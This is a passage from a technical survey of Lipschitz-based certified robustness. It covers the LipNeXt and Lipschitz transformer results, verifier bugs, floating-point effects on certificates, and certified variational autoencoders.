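Image networks usually combine neighboring pixels by convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. The weights form the kernel. Brau and colleagues know of no manifold update that works directly on kernels, and LipNeXt avoids this problem by not using kernels. At each pixel, the network stores a list of numbers, its channels. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels within each pixel. Between these steps, the network shifts some channels by one pixel, so the next matrix combines values from neighboring pixels. By default, a sixteenth of the channels move in each of the four directions and the rest stay in place.

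Hu and colleagues justify the shift with a theorem about convolutions that act on one channel and wrap around at the image's edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign. A kernel that averages two neighbors, for example, doesn't preserve distances, because it turns both the row 1, −1, 1, −1 and a row of zeros into zeros.

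To see why, suppose a kernel has several nonzero entries, the first equal to a and the last equal to b. Take two images with one bright pixel each, placed so that their outputs overlap at a single pixel, where one output equals a and the other equals b. The images are perpendicular as vectors, but their outputs have inner product ab, which is not zero. A linear map that preserves distances also preserves right angles, so this convolution doesn't preserve distances. The argument requires the kernel to be small compared with the image, as 3 × 3 kernels normally are. Hu and colleagues state the theorem without that condition, which makes it slightly too strong. On a row of four pixels, for example, the kernel (½, ½, ½, −½) also preserves all distances.

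A complete block computes

β-Abs(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b),

where X is the input, R and M are orthogonal matrices, and S is the shift. The learned constants p and b don't affect distances. The constant p differs from pixel to pixel and tells the network where in the image it is, which helps because the wraparound joins opposite edges. Without any shift, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all the channels also hurt, giving 79.0%.

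The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels, three quarters by default, and leaves the others unchanged. Its slope is always 1 or −1, so, like sorting, it preserves the gradient's norm. With an orthogonal matrix before and after it, β-Abs can reproduce the MaxMin activation. For example, rotating the pair (1, 3) by 45 degrees gives (−1.41, 2.83), taking the absolute value of the first entry gives (1.41, 2.83), and rotating back gives (3, 1), as MaxMin would. When Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt with MaxMin instead, clean accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower and certified accuracy 0.5 points lower.

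After the last block, the network computes the Euclidean length of each channel's values across all pixels. This length can't change by more than the values themselves do, so the whole network remains 1-Lipschitz.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The smallest radius in the standard comparison is 36/255, or about 0.141, in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation of this size can change one color value in a CIFAR-10 image by 36 of the 255 brightness steps, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 steps each.

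The earlier networks in the table below use reparameterization. Cayley and BRONet have exactly orthogonal layers, while AOL and SLL cap each layer's Lipschitz constant at 1 and become nearly orthogonal during training. "Generated data" means additional training images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Hu and colleagues report these percentages:

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
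|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley (2021) | 21M | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL (2022) | 136M | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| SLL (2023) | 236M | no | 73.3 | 64.8 | 55.7 | 47.1 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| Cayley, later version | 68M | yes | 86.7 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 54.3 |
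| BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At similar size and without generated data, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only 0.6 points higher than BRONet's at radius 36/255, but 3.4 points higher at 108/255. The new training algorithm and architecture matter mainly because they make larger networks practical.

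Network size and training data affect accuracy differently. Adding generated images to the 256M network's training data raised clean accuracy by 3.2 points and certified accuracy by 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points at the three radii. Then doubling the parameters raised clean accuracy by 4.5 points but certified accuracy at the two larger radii by less than 1 point. Without generated data, making the network four times larger reduced certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to robust overfitting, in which a large network learns to make robust predictions on a small training set but not on new images.

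The two Cayley networks suggest that little of the progress since 2021 required a new way to enforce orthogonality. With the same transform, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by 16.3 points when researchers used a larger network, changed the training procedure and added generated data. They made these changes together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The largest LipNeXt is only 4.0 points better than the improved Cayley network.

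AOL gives up clean accuracy to certify larger radii. At 108/255, its certified accuracy is 5.7 points higher than that of the 256M LipNeXt trained on the same data, but its clean accuracy is 13.4 points lower. This may be partly due to its loss, which Brau and colleagues describe as using a temperature to favor large radii. LipNeXt beats AOL at every radius when it is also trained on generated data, but the comparison includes no AOL network trained that way.

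### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 classes and was long the weak point of Lipschitz methods. Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the radius 36/255 and for radius 1, which researchers commonly use for randomized smoothing. LiResNet, an earlier network in the comparison, controls its Lipschitz constant with a penalty. The results in percent were:

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified, 1 |
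|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The improvement at radius 1 is large, but at 36/255 the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies only 0.5 points more than an 86-million-parameter BRONet trained with generated data. LipNeXt's clean accuracy is 4.7 points higher. Hu and colleagues did not use generated data on ImageNet, so LipNeXt may have room to improve there.

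They studied scaling on a random subset of 400 ImageNet classes, at radius 1. In the table, each step down doubles the number of parameters, either by widening the network or by adding blocks.

| Width (32 blocks) | Clean | Certified | Blocks (width 2,048) | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 8 | 30.7 | 22.4 |
| 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 | 16 | 43.5 | 24.7 |
| 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 | 32 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
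| 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 | 64 | 47.0 | 26.9 |
| 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 | 128 | 47.5 | 26.8 |

Each time the network is doubled in size by widening it, certified accuracy rises by 1.6 to 2.0 points, with no sign of leveling off. At that rate, another ten points would take a network roughly 50 times larger. Adding depth seems to stop helping after 64 blocks, but this is less certain. In a second comparison, of networks that all have one billion parameters, Hu and colleagues list the network with 128 blocks and width 2,048 again, this time with 50.1% clean and 28.9% certified accuracy.

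### What the constraint costs

An ordinary ResNet-56, with fewer than a million parameters, classifies about 93% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The largest LipNeXt nearly matches this clean accuracy, but it has several hundred times as many parameters and was trained with generated data. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76% with some 25 million parameters. The best LipNeXt has about 80 times as many parameters and reaches 57.0%, still about 19 points below the ResNet-50, a design from 2015.

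Part of this gap comes from the training margins rather than the Lipschitz constraint. The two-billion-parameter networks for radii 36/255 and 1 have the same layers and the same constraint, but their clean accuracies differ by 16 points because they were trained for different margins. Hu and colleagues set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius. Béthune and colleagues likewise found that the loss determines much of the trade-off. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap is due to the constraint, because LipNeXt also lacks convolutions and other components that ordinary networks use.

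### Adjusting the constant during training

LipNeXt fixes L at 1 and uses the loss to control the trade-off between accuracy and radius. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) instead lets L change during training and uses calibration to choose it. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

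A low L can force a classifier to be underconfident. Take two classes and an input at distance 0.5 from the boundary between them. With L = 1, the gap between the scores is at most √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71. Softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities, then gives a confidence of at most 67%, even if the classifier is always right about such inputs. With L = 32, the gap can reach 22.6, which allows a confidence of almost 100%.

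The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides a finished network's scores by a number T that researchers fit on held-out data. This also divides L by T, so the certified radii don't change. LiST makes the correction during training. After each epoch, it finds the best T and replaces L with L/T. For example, if L is 16, it rises to 20 when the network is underconfident with T = 0.8, and falls to 12.8 when the network is overconfident with T = 1.25. Training then continues under the new limit, which can change the network's decision boundary and its radii.

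In runs from four different starting values, L rose, then fell, and settled at the same value each time. Training then fixes L and adds the held-out images to the training set. In one experiment the calibrated constant was about 32. Correcting a 1-Lipschitz network after training would have given 1.85, because that network was much less accurate and so lower confidence was warranted. Calibration selects one compromise between accuracy and robustness, which may not be the one a user wants. Chiron and colleagues obtain other compromises by changing an offset in the loss, and the networks remain calibrated.

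### Whether the constant is correct

Power iteration, the usual algorithm for the spectral norm, approaches it from below. For a matrix M, it repeatedly multiplies a vector by MᵀM and measures how much M stretches the result. If M triples one coordinate and doubles the other, and the starting vector is (1, 1), the first three estimates are 2.55, 2.86 and 2.97, all below the true value of 3. In a network with ten such layers, stopping at 2.86 would make every radius about 62% too large.

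Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces M with MᵀM, which squares the norm each time. It then takes the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and undoes the squaring with square roots. For the same matrix it gives 3.61, 3.14 and 3.01. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier that uses this method with exact fractions. Its code was proved correct in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. On a simple CIFAR-10 network, the certifier gave a certified accuracy of 35.95%, which is 0.22 percentage points below the result from the unverified code that Leino and colleagues had published for their reject-output method.

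Tobler and colleagues also found ways to exploit that published code. Repeatedly halving the weights in one layer and doubling those in the next leaves the network's function unchanged, but after this rescaling, a bug in the power iteration made the computed L far too small. This bug produced the false certificates for handwritten digits at radius 1.58. Within that distance, Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. Because of another bug, the code certified any input whose class scores were all equal, at any radius.

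LipNeXt doesn't need power iteration, because its matrices are orthogonal and so have norm 1. Its guarantee depends instead on how accurately the computer stores and applies them. Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with a relative rounding error of up to 1/256. They consider this an advantage, since LiResNet sometimes overflowed in bfloat16 and BRONet's complex-number arithmetic can't make full use of low-precision hardware. But rounding this coarse leaves the matrices only approximately orthogonal. If each of 32 blocks had a norm of 1.01, L could be as high as 1.37, which would reduce a certified radius of 0.141 to about 0.103. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of LipNeXt's constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

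Anyone with the trained weights can check for this error by computing upper bounds on the norms of the stored matrices. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reduced the time for this computation on the simple CIFAR-10 network from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds by running Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic, with proven limits on its rounding error.

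Rounding while the network runs is harder to handle. Murray points out that a network in computer arithmetic is not Lipschitz for any L, because rounding can move the outputs of two almost identical inputs apart by a fixed amount. Murray's certificate therefore requires the score gap to exceed the usual Lipschitz allowance plus a bound on the rounding errors at the original input and at every input within ε of it. In 32-bit arithmetic, the share of handwritten digits with a certificate fell only from 95.74% to 95.50%. For CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, and comparing the network with a 64-bit run raised it to 32.95%.

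Much of that loss is due to caution. At the standard radii, Murray found no false certificate for any test image on normally trained 32-bit networks. The false certificates that did occur had radii of about 0.000002 or less. An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage by adding a huge constant in one layer and canceling it in the next, which leaves large rounding errors. On a CIFAR-10 network altered this way, Murray found that 370 of the certified test images (7.9%) had a differently classified image within the certified radius.

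Murray's method certifies nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. Its bounds are useful only if the number of inputs to a layer times the relative rounding error is far below 1. For the largest LipNeXt, which has width 5,792, this product is about 23 in bfloat16. The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes 16-bit additions. Many accelerators do the additions in 32 bits, but Murray's theory does not yet cover that case. Hu and colleagues' certified accuracies thus apply to LipNeXt in exact arithmetic. A user could run the trained network in 32-bit arithmetic, where the product is about 0.0003.

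## Transformers trained under a Lipschitz bound

Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". Attention is the central operation of the transformer, the architecture of today's language models and many image models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) and represents each token by a vector called its embedding. Attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors, using weights computed from those same vectors.

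### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, usually divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in each of these two vectors. A softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the token's output is the weighted average of the values. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that if the inputs can be arbitrarily large, this layer has no finite Lipschitz constant in ℓ2, ℓ∞ or any other p-norm.

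Two tokens with one number each are enough to see why. Call them s and t, and set all the learned weights to 1. The first token's score is s² with itself and s·t with the second token, so its output is

f(s, t) = (e^(s²)·s + e^(st)·t) / (e^(s²) + e^(st)).

At s = 0 both scores are zero, so both weights are ½ and the output is t/2. The slope with respect to s there is t²/4 + ½, which is 1.5 for t = 2, 25.5 for t = 10 and 2,500.5 for t = 100. With t = 10, moving s from 0 to 0.1 raises the second token's weight from 0.50 to 0.73 and the output from 5 to 7.3.

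The slope grows because t enters twice. The score s·t changes t times as fast as s, and the resulting shift in the weights moves the output between two values t apart. The softmax does not cause this growth, since *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) gives it a constant of ½ in every p-norm.

Real inputs are bounded, and attention has a Lipschitz constant on a bounded region. Kim and colleagues warn that this constant can be too large to be useful. In the example, limiting both tokens to between −10 and 10 still allows a slope of 25.5. In a deep network, the range of inputs to each attention layer also depends on the weights of all the layers before it.

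### Repairs

Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. In the two-token example, the scores become 0 and −(s − t)², so a distant token gets almost no weight, and the slope with respect to s never exceeds about 1.3. The slope stays bounded only if queries and keys use the same matrix, because every token is then at distance zero from itself and gets more weight than distant ones. With different matrices, two distant tokens can have equal weight, and a small movement can shift most of that weight to one of them. The Lipschitz bound also grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as log N in the ℓ∞ norm and √N·log N in the ℓ2 norm.

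*LipsFormer* (2023) uses cosine similarity, which divides each query and key by its length before taking the dot product, so large inputs can't produce large scores. This needs only bounded weight matrices and a small smoothing constant that prevents division by zero. The inverse square root of that constant multiplies the Lipschitz bound, so a constant of 10⁻⁶ contributes a factor of 1,000. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) points out that the official LipsFormer code sets the constant to zero, which may rule out any finite bound.

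A third repair keeps the dot product but divides it by d instead of √d. Attention is then 1-Lipschitz as long as its queries, keys and values have size at most 1, with size measured as described below. For larger inputs, the bound is the size of the values times the larger of the query and key sizes. If all three have size 4, the bound is 16.

Most transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of each token's vector and divides by its standard deviation. Brau and colleagues note that the slope of this operation grows without bound as the token's variance approaches zero. Implementations usually add a small constant to the variance, but with a typical value of 10⁻⁵ the slope can still reach about 316. LipsFormer subtracts the mean without dividing, and Newhouse and colleagues remove the normalization altogether.

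Kim and colleagues tested their repair on a small language task, predicting the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. With six layers and a fixed learning rate, the test loss was 1.021 for ordinary attention and 1.023 for distance-based attention with shared matrices. Dividing each attention layer by its bound, so that its Lipschitz constant was at most 1, raised the loss to 1.103. Increasing the depth to 16 layers lowered it to 1.029. Ordinary attention didn't train beyond ten layers under the same conditions, so the constraint also made training more stable. The constraint covered only the attention layers, so the experiment gives no Lipschitz bound for the whole model.

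### Enforcing a bound on the whole model

Newhouse and colleagues bounded every part of the network throughout training. They first chose an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. AdamW, the usual choice, doesn't limit the spectral norm of an update. Muon, a newer optimizer, makes all the singular values of an update roughly equal, so the learning rate η limits the update's norm. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a fraction λη at each step, then strictly limits the norm of each weight matrix. A matrix of norm w has norm at most w(1 − λη) + η after the next step, so w can't grow past 1/λ, which is 10 when λ = 0.1.

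They also tested more direct constraints. Spectral normalization divides the whole matrix by its largest singular value, which shrinks the small singular values too. Their method, the spectral soft cap, shrinks mainly the large ones. It applies the polynomial x − αx³ to every singular value and then x + αx³ to the result, using only matrix multiplications. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 becomes 0.973 and one of 0.2 stays at 0.200. They choose α so that the shrinkage cancels the largest increase a Muon update could cause. Across 2,400 small training runs, Muon gave lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW.

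The residual connections also had to change. An ordinary transformer adds each block's output to its input, which can double the Lipschitz constant at every block even if the block is 1-Lipschitz. In a network with 24 residual connections, Newhouse and colleagues instead take 23/24 of the input plus 1/24 of the block's output, an average that is 1-Lipschitz if the block is.

They measure a vector by its root mean square (RMS), the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of entries, and a sequence by the largest RMS among its tokens. A bound of L therefore means that if no token's embedding moves by more than r, no position's output moves by more than L·r. These bounds must be converted before they can be compared with the ℓ2 constants of image classifiers. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small CIFAR-10 classifiers, fully connected networks without attention, that both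 reached about 45% accuracy. The network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. With 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, these correspond to ℓ2 constants of about 0.87 and 435. Under ℓ2 attacks on 2,000 test images, the Muon network's accuracy fell more slowly, which is evidence of empirical robustness, but Newhouse and colleagues did not report certified accuracy.

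### Results on text

A transformer with two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2, trained on a million characters of Shakespeare, predicted 60% of the next characters correctly. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline trained for more steps, though Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. With a bound of about 6, the loss fell to 1.20.

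Internet text was much harder. The next table compares transformers with about 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly, the cap is the largest norm allowed for any weight matrix, and the last column gives the largest activation observed.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4 | 3.280 | 148,480 |
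| Cap 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 | 5.047 | 14 |
| Cap 8, soft cap | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 | 3.567 | 292 |
| Cap 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 | 3.280 | 160 |
| LipsFormer | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1 | 4.130 | 61 |

The model with a bound of 10 is slightly more than half as accurate as the baseline. Its loss of 5.047 is equivalent to guessing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with about 27 for the baseline. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be useful as a certificate. The same architecture without weight constraints diverged during training, so the constraints replaced the usual stabilizing measures.

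Even the bound of 10 may not hold exactly. Newhouse and colleagues approximate spectral normalization with two iterations, and in practice the norms exceed their cap by around 10%, so a certificate would have to use the norms of the trained weights. The layers also multiply matrices in 8-bit arithmetic, which is coarser than the 16-bit arithmetic that already complicates LipNeXt's guarantee.

### Why 10²⁶⁴ does not measure sensitivity

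The bound becomes so large because the calculation assumes the worst case at every layer and compounds the results. With a cap of 16, the two matrices in a fully connected block can together enlarge a vector by a factor of 16 × 16 = 256, or about 227 after the correction for the activation function. The residual connection gives the block's output a weight of 1/24, which still lets activations grow about tenfold per block. Twelve such blocks can let activations grow by a factor of more than 10¹², before counting attention. Since the bound for attention grows with the square of input size, a late attention layer can contribute a factor above 10²⁰ on its own.

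In practice, the largest activation in the model with the 10²⁶⁴ bound was 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens. To approach the bound, an input would have to produce enormous activations and line up with the direction that each matrix stretches most. The image networks AlexNet and GoogleNet also showed a gap between computed bounds and observed stretches, though a far smaller one.

However, small activations don't prove that the model is insensitive to changes in its input, because an output can stay small and still change abruptly. Attacks would give a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant, but Newhouse and colleagues attacked only their image classifiers, so the language model's true constant could be modest or very large.

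Using the attention weights that actually occur could give a tighter bound. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives such a local bound and checks it on ViT-L, a large image transformer. The softmax responds least when a token puts all its weight on one other token or spreads it evenly over many, but a global bound can't be lowered for either case. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz transformers more useful for stable training than for certification.

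### Certifying ordinary attention on a bounded region

Bound propagation methods such as IBP do not need a global Lipschitz constant, because attention has bounded outputs on a bounded box of inputs. However, the bounds are hard to keep tight through the softmax and the products of queries and keys.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly: finding the smallest possible attention-weighted average of some fixed numbers, given only an interval for each attention score. The paper proves that the minimum occurs when the scores for the smallest numbers are at the top of their intervals and the rest are at the bottom. For 16 tokens, sorting the numbers reduces the combinations to check from 65,536 to 17. No method that uses only the intervals can give a tighter bound.

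The experiments used small image transformers. For a model that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, using 16 patches per image, the method certified 77.8% of correctly classified images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, compared with 20.3% for CROWN, a standard bound-propagation method. With all ten digits, it certified 12.9% at radius 0.02 and 1.2% at 0.03. A radius of 0.03 lets each pixel shift by less than 8 of the 255 brightness steps, so the certificates cover only small perturbations even on this easy dataset.

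*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tightened the bounds on the products instead. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at most x and at most y. Earlier verifiers always used one of these two linear bounds. Liu and colleagues use a blend, αy + (1 − α)x, and search for the α that gives the best final certificate. They tested the method on sentiment classifiers with up to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, changing the embedding of one word at a time. The largest verified radius was up to 3.6 times that of the earlier method. On the six-layer classifier for movie reviews, the average time per task rose from 11 to 974 seconds.

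Methods based on noise can handle larger transformers because they don't have to bound attention. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) evaluates one such method on ImageNet with ViT-Base, a standard image transformer. Each certificate takes 300 noisy runs and gives a probabilistic guarantee.

### What a bound means for text

An attacker can change a pixel slightly but must replace a token entirely. A guarantee for small changes to an embedding therefore covers replacing a token only if the new token's embedding lies within the certified distance of the original. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the certified region around a word may contain few meaningful alternatives.

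The model with a bound of 10 chooses among roughly 50,000 tokens, and the RMS norm allows the whole change in its scores to fall on just two of them. A gap of 5 between the top two scores would therefore certify a radius of only about 0.0016. For comparison, two unrelated embeddings of RMS size 1, at right angles to each other, are 1.41 apart.

A much tighter bound would still be useful. Because the norm takes the largest change to any token, one certificate would cover replacements at every position at once. A verifier can also target synonym replacements directly. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) draw a box around the embeddings of a word and up to eight synonyms, so that a single calculation covers every combination of substitutions. They apply this method to state-space models, an alternative to transformers that reads text with a fixed-size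 memory.

Such a bound doesn't cover inserted or deleted words, since it compares sequences of the same length. It also measures distance between embeddings, which may not match difference in meaning. If "safe" and "unsafe" have nearby embeddings, a certificate could guarantee that the model gives the same answer whichever word appears, which may be the wrong behavior. When a model writes a long answer by always choosing the highest-scoring token, the certificate has to hold at every step, because a changed token becomes part of the input for every later step.

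## Lipschitz-VAE: a certified variational autoencoder with both restrictions

Barrett and colleagues extended Lipschitz certification to variational autoencoders (VAEs) with the Lipschitz-VAE, which limits the Lipschitz constants of the encoder and decoder. They also fixed the encoder variance so that they could state, before training, a guarantee that covers every input.

### Two ways to attack a VAE

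In a latent-space attack, the attacker chooses a target image and searches for a perturbation, no larger than ε, that makes the encoder's Gaussian for the altered input as similar as possible to its Gaussian for the target, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The decoder then receives much the same codes as it would for the target, so it produces an image similar to the target. In one demonstration, Barrett and colleagues altered a handwritten 7 so that the model reconstructed something like a 2.

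In a maximum-damage attack, the attacker looks for the perturbation that moves the reconstruction furthest, without aiming for a particular target. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020) introduced this attack and a formal criterion for robustness in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*. They call a VAE r-robust to a perturbation if the reconstruction is more likely than not to stay within distance r of the original one.

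Barrett and colleagues let the user choose the failure probability δ, and they compare two independently drawn reconstructions, one of the clean input and one of the perturbed input. The older criterion corresponds to δ = 0.5.

### From Lipschitz constants to a failure probability

The guarantee depends on three Lipschitz constants: a for the decoder, b for the encoder mean μ(x), and c for the encoder's standard deviations σ(x). Let x′ be a perturbed input at distance ε from x, and let z and z′ be codes drawn for x and x′. The decoder stretches distances by a factor of at most a, so the reconstructions can differ by more than r only if the codes differ by more than r/a.

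The difference z′ − z is also Gaussian. Its center is μ(x′) − μ(x), and its variance in each direction is the sum of the two encoder variances. The average squared distance between the codes is therefore

‖μ(x′) − μ(x)‖² + ‖σ(x′)‖² + ‖σ(x)‖².

The first term is at most b²ε². In the second, ‖σ(x′)‖ can exceed ‖σ(x)‖ by at most cε, and Barrett and colleagues bound the last two terms together by (cε + 2‖σ(x)‖)². They then use Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative reaches a threshold with probability at most its average divided by the threshold. With (r/a)² as the threshold, this gives

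failure probability ≤ a²[b²ε² + (cε + 2‖σ(x)‖)²] / r².

The variance enters through ‖σ(x)‖, which measures the noise present without an attack, and through cε, the most that an attack can add to that noise.

### A certificate for one input

Nothing so far prevents the encoder from learning its variance. To find the certified radius for a particular input, set the bound equal to δ and solve for ε. The equation is quadratic,

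(b² + c²)ε² + 4c‖σ(x)‖ε + 4‖σ(x)‖² − δ(r/a)² = 0,

and its larger solution is

ε = [√((b² + c²)·δ(r/a)² − 4b²‖σ(x)‖²) − 2c‖σ(x)‖] / (b² + c²).

For a = b = c = 5, r = 8, δ = 0.5 and ‖σ(x)‖ = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.139. Raising a, b and c to 10 reduces it to 0.029.

The formula that Barrett and colleagues print for this radius contains ‖σ(x)‖ where the quadratic in their proof has ‖σ(x)‖², so the two give different radii. When ‖σ(x)‖ is below 1, the error only makes the certified radius too small. It lowers 0.139 to 0.114, and with constants of 10 it leaves no certificate. When ‖σ(x)‖ is above 1, the printed formula can give a radius that is too large.

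### A certificate for every input, before training

Fixing the standard deviations at a chosen σ gives one radius for all inputs, which a designer can compute before training. The constant c drops out, and the radius becomes

ε = √(δ(r/a)² − 4‖σ‖²) / b.

Let r = 8, δ = 0.5 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, as before. With a = b = 5, δ(r/a)² is 0.5 × 1.6² = 1.28 and 4‖σ‖² is 0.04, so the radius is √(1.28 − 0.04)/5, or about 0.22. With a = b = 10, the radius is √0.28/10, or about 0.053. Doubling a and b divides the radius by more than four.

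Capping the variance would work just as well as fixing it. If ‖σ(x)‖ is at most S for every input x, the two variance terms add up to at most 2S². The formula already allows for 4S², so it holds for any c with S in place of ‖σ‖. The encoder could then still learn a different variance for each input, up to the cap. Barrett and colleagues mention this option but develop the fixed-variance version.

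The cap on ‖σ‖ would have to be low, because the formula gives no guarantee once ‖σ‖ reaches √δ·r/(2a), which is 0.57 for a = 5 and 0.28 for a = 10. When their encoders learn the standard deviations, a sigmoid keeps each one below 1, but with ten latent dimensions ‖σ‖ can still approach √10, or about 3.2.

Even the better of the two certificates is modest. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an input change of size 0.22 can shift each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by about 2 of the 255 brightness steps. A tolerance of r = 8 allows 64 pixels of the reconstruction to flip from black to white, roughly the area of a pen stroke. With δ = 0.5, the change in the reconstruction may exceed this tolerance in up to half of the draws.

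### Smaller failure probabilities

Markov's inequality uses only the average squared distance and ignores how rarely a Gaussian strays far from its center. Barrett and colleagues therefore derive a second bound. They subtract the largest possible shift of the mean, bε, from the allowance r/a, and then bound the probability that the noise alone exceeds what is left. The squared length of standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a chi-squared distribution, whose tail shrinks exponentially. For d of at least 2 and a fixed variance, the result is

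failure probability ≤ C · u^(d/2) · e^(−u/2) / (u − d + 2), with u = (r/a − bε)² / (4‖σ‖²).

Here C depends only on d, bε must not exceed r/a, and u must be larger than d − 2. No simple formula gives the radius, but a computer can find it numerically. The certificate is the larger of the two radii. For d = 10, r = 8 and ‖σ‖ = 0.1, the bounds give:

| Failure probability δ | Markov, a = b = 5 | Chi-squared, a = b = 5 | Markov, a = b = 10 | Chi-squared, a = b = 10 |
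|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.053 | 0.012 |
| 0.05 | 0.059 | 0.15 | none | none |
| 0.01 | none | 0.13 | none | none |

The Markov bound is better at δ = 0.5, but the chi-squared bound allows guarantees of 95% or 99% at a useful radius. With constants of 10, neither bound certifies anything at those levels.

In both bounds, noise can only reduce the certificate. If the model decoded the encoder mean instead of sampling, the reconstruction could move by at most abε. With a = b = 5, this bound would certify a radius of 8/25 = 0.32 with no failure probability. Barrett and colleagues assume the model samples when in use, because sampling may be critical to the robustness of a later task that relies on the VAE.

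### Building the networks

The encoder mean, the encoder deviation and the decoder are separate networks, each with three fully connected layers and 512 hidden units. To give a network the Lipschitz constant M, Barrett and colleagues make every weight matrix orthonormal, use the GroupSort activation, and multiply each layer by the cube root of M (1.71 for M = 5).

Barrett and colleagues keep the matrices orthonormal with Björck's algorithm, which repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each round turns a singular value s into s(3 − s²)/2, so 0.8 becomes 0.944, then 0.995, then 0.99997. In exact arithmetic, the result never exceeds 1 if the starting values are below 2, so the bound holds even if the algorithm stops early. Stopping power iteration early, by contrast, can underestimate the largest singular value. They use three rounds for most of training and 50 in a final phase.

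The certificates are smaller than they need to be because they don't account for the decoder's final sigmoid, whose slope never exceeds ¼. In the algorithm as printed, the scaling comes before the activation, so a decoder built for a = 5 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.25. Using 1.25 instead of 5 in the fixed-variance formula raises the radius from 0.22 to about 0.90 without any change to the network.

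### What the experiments found

Barrett and colleagues trained their models on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. They ran all the training on a 2017 laptop, so the experiments are small.

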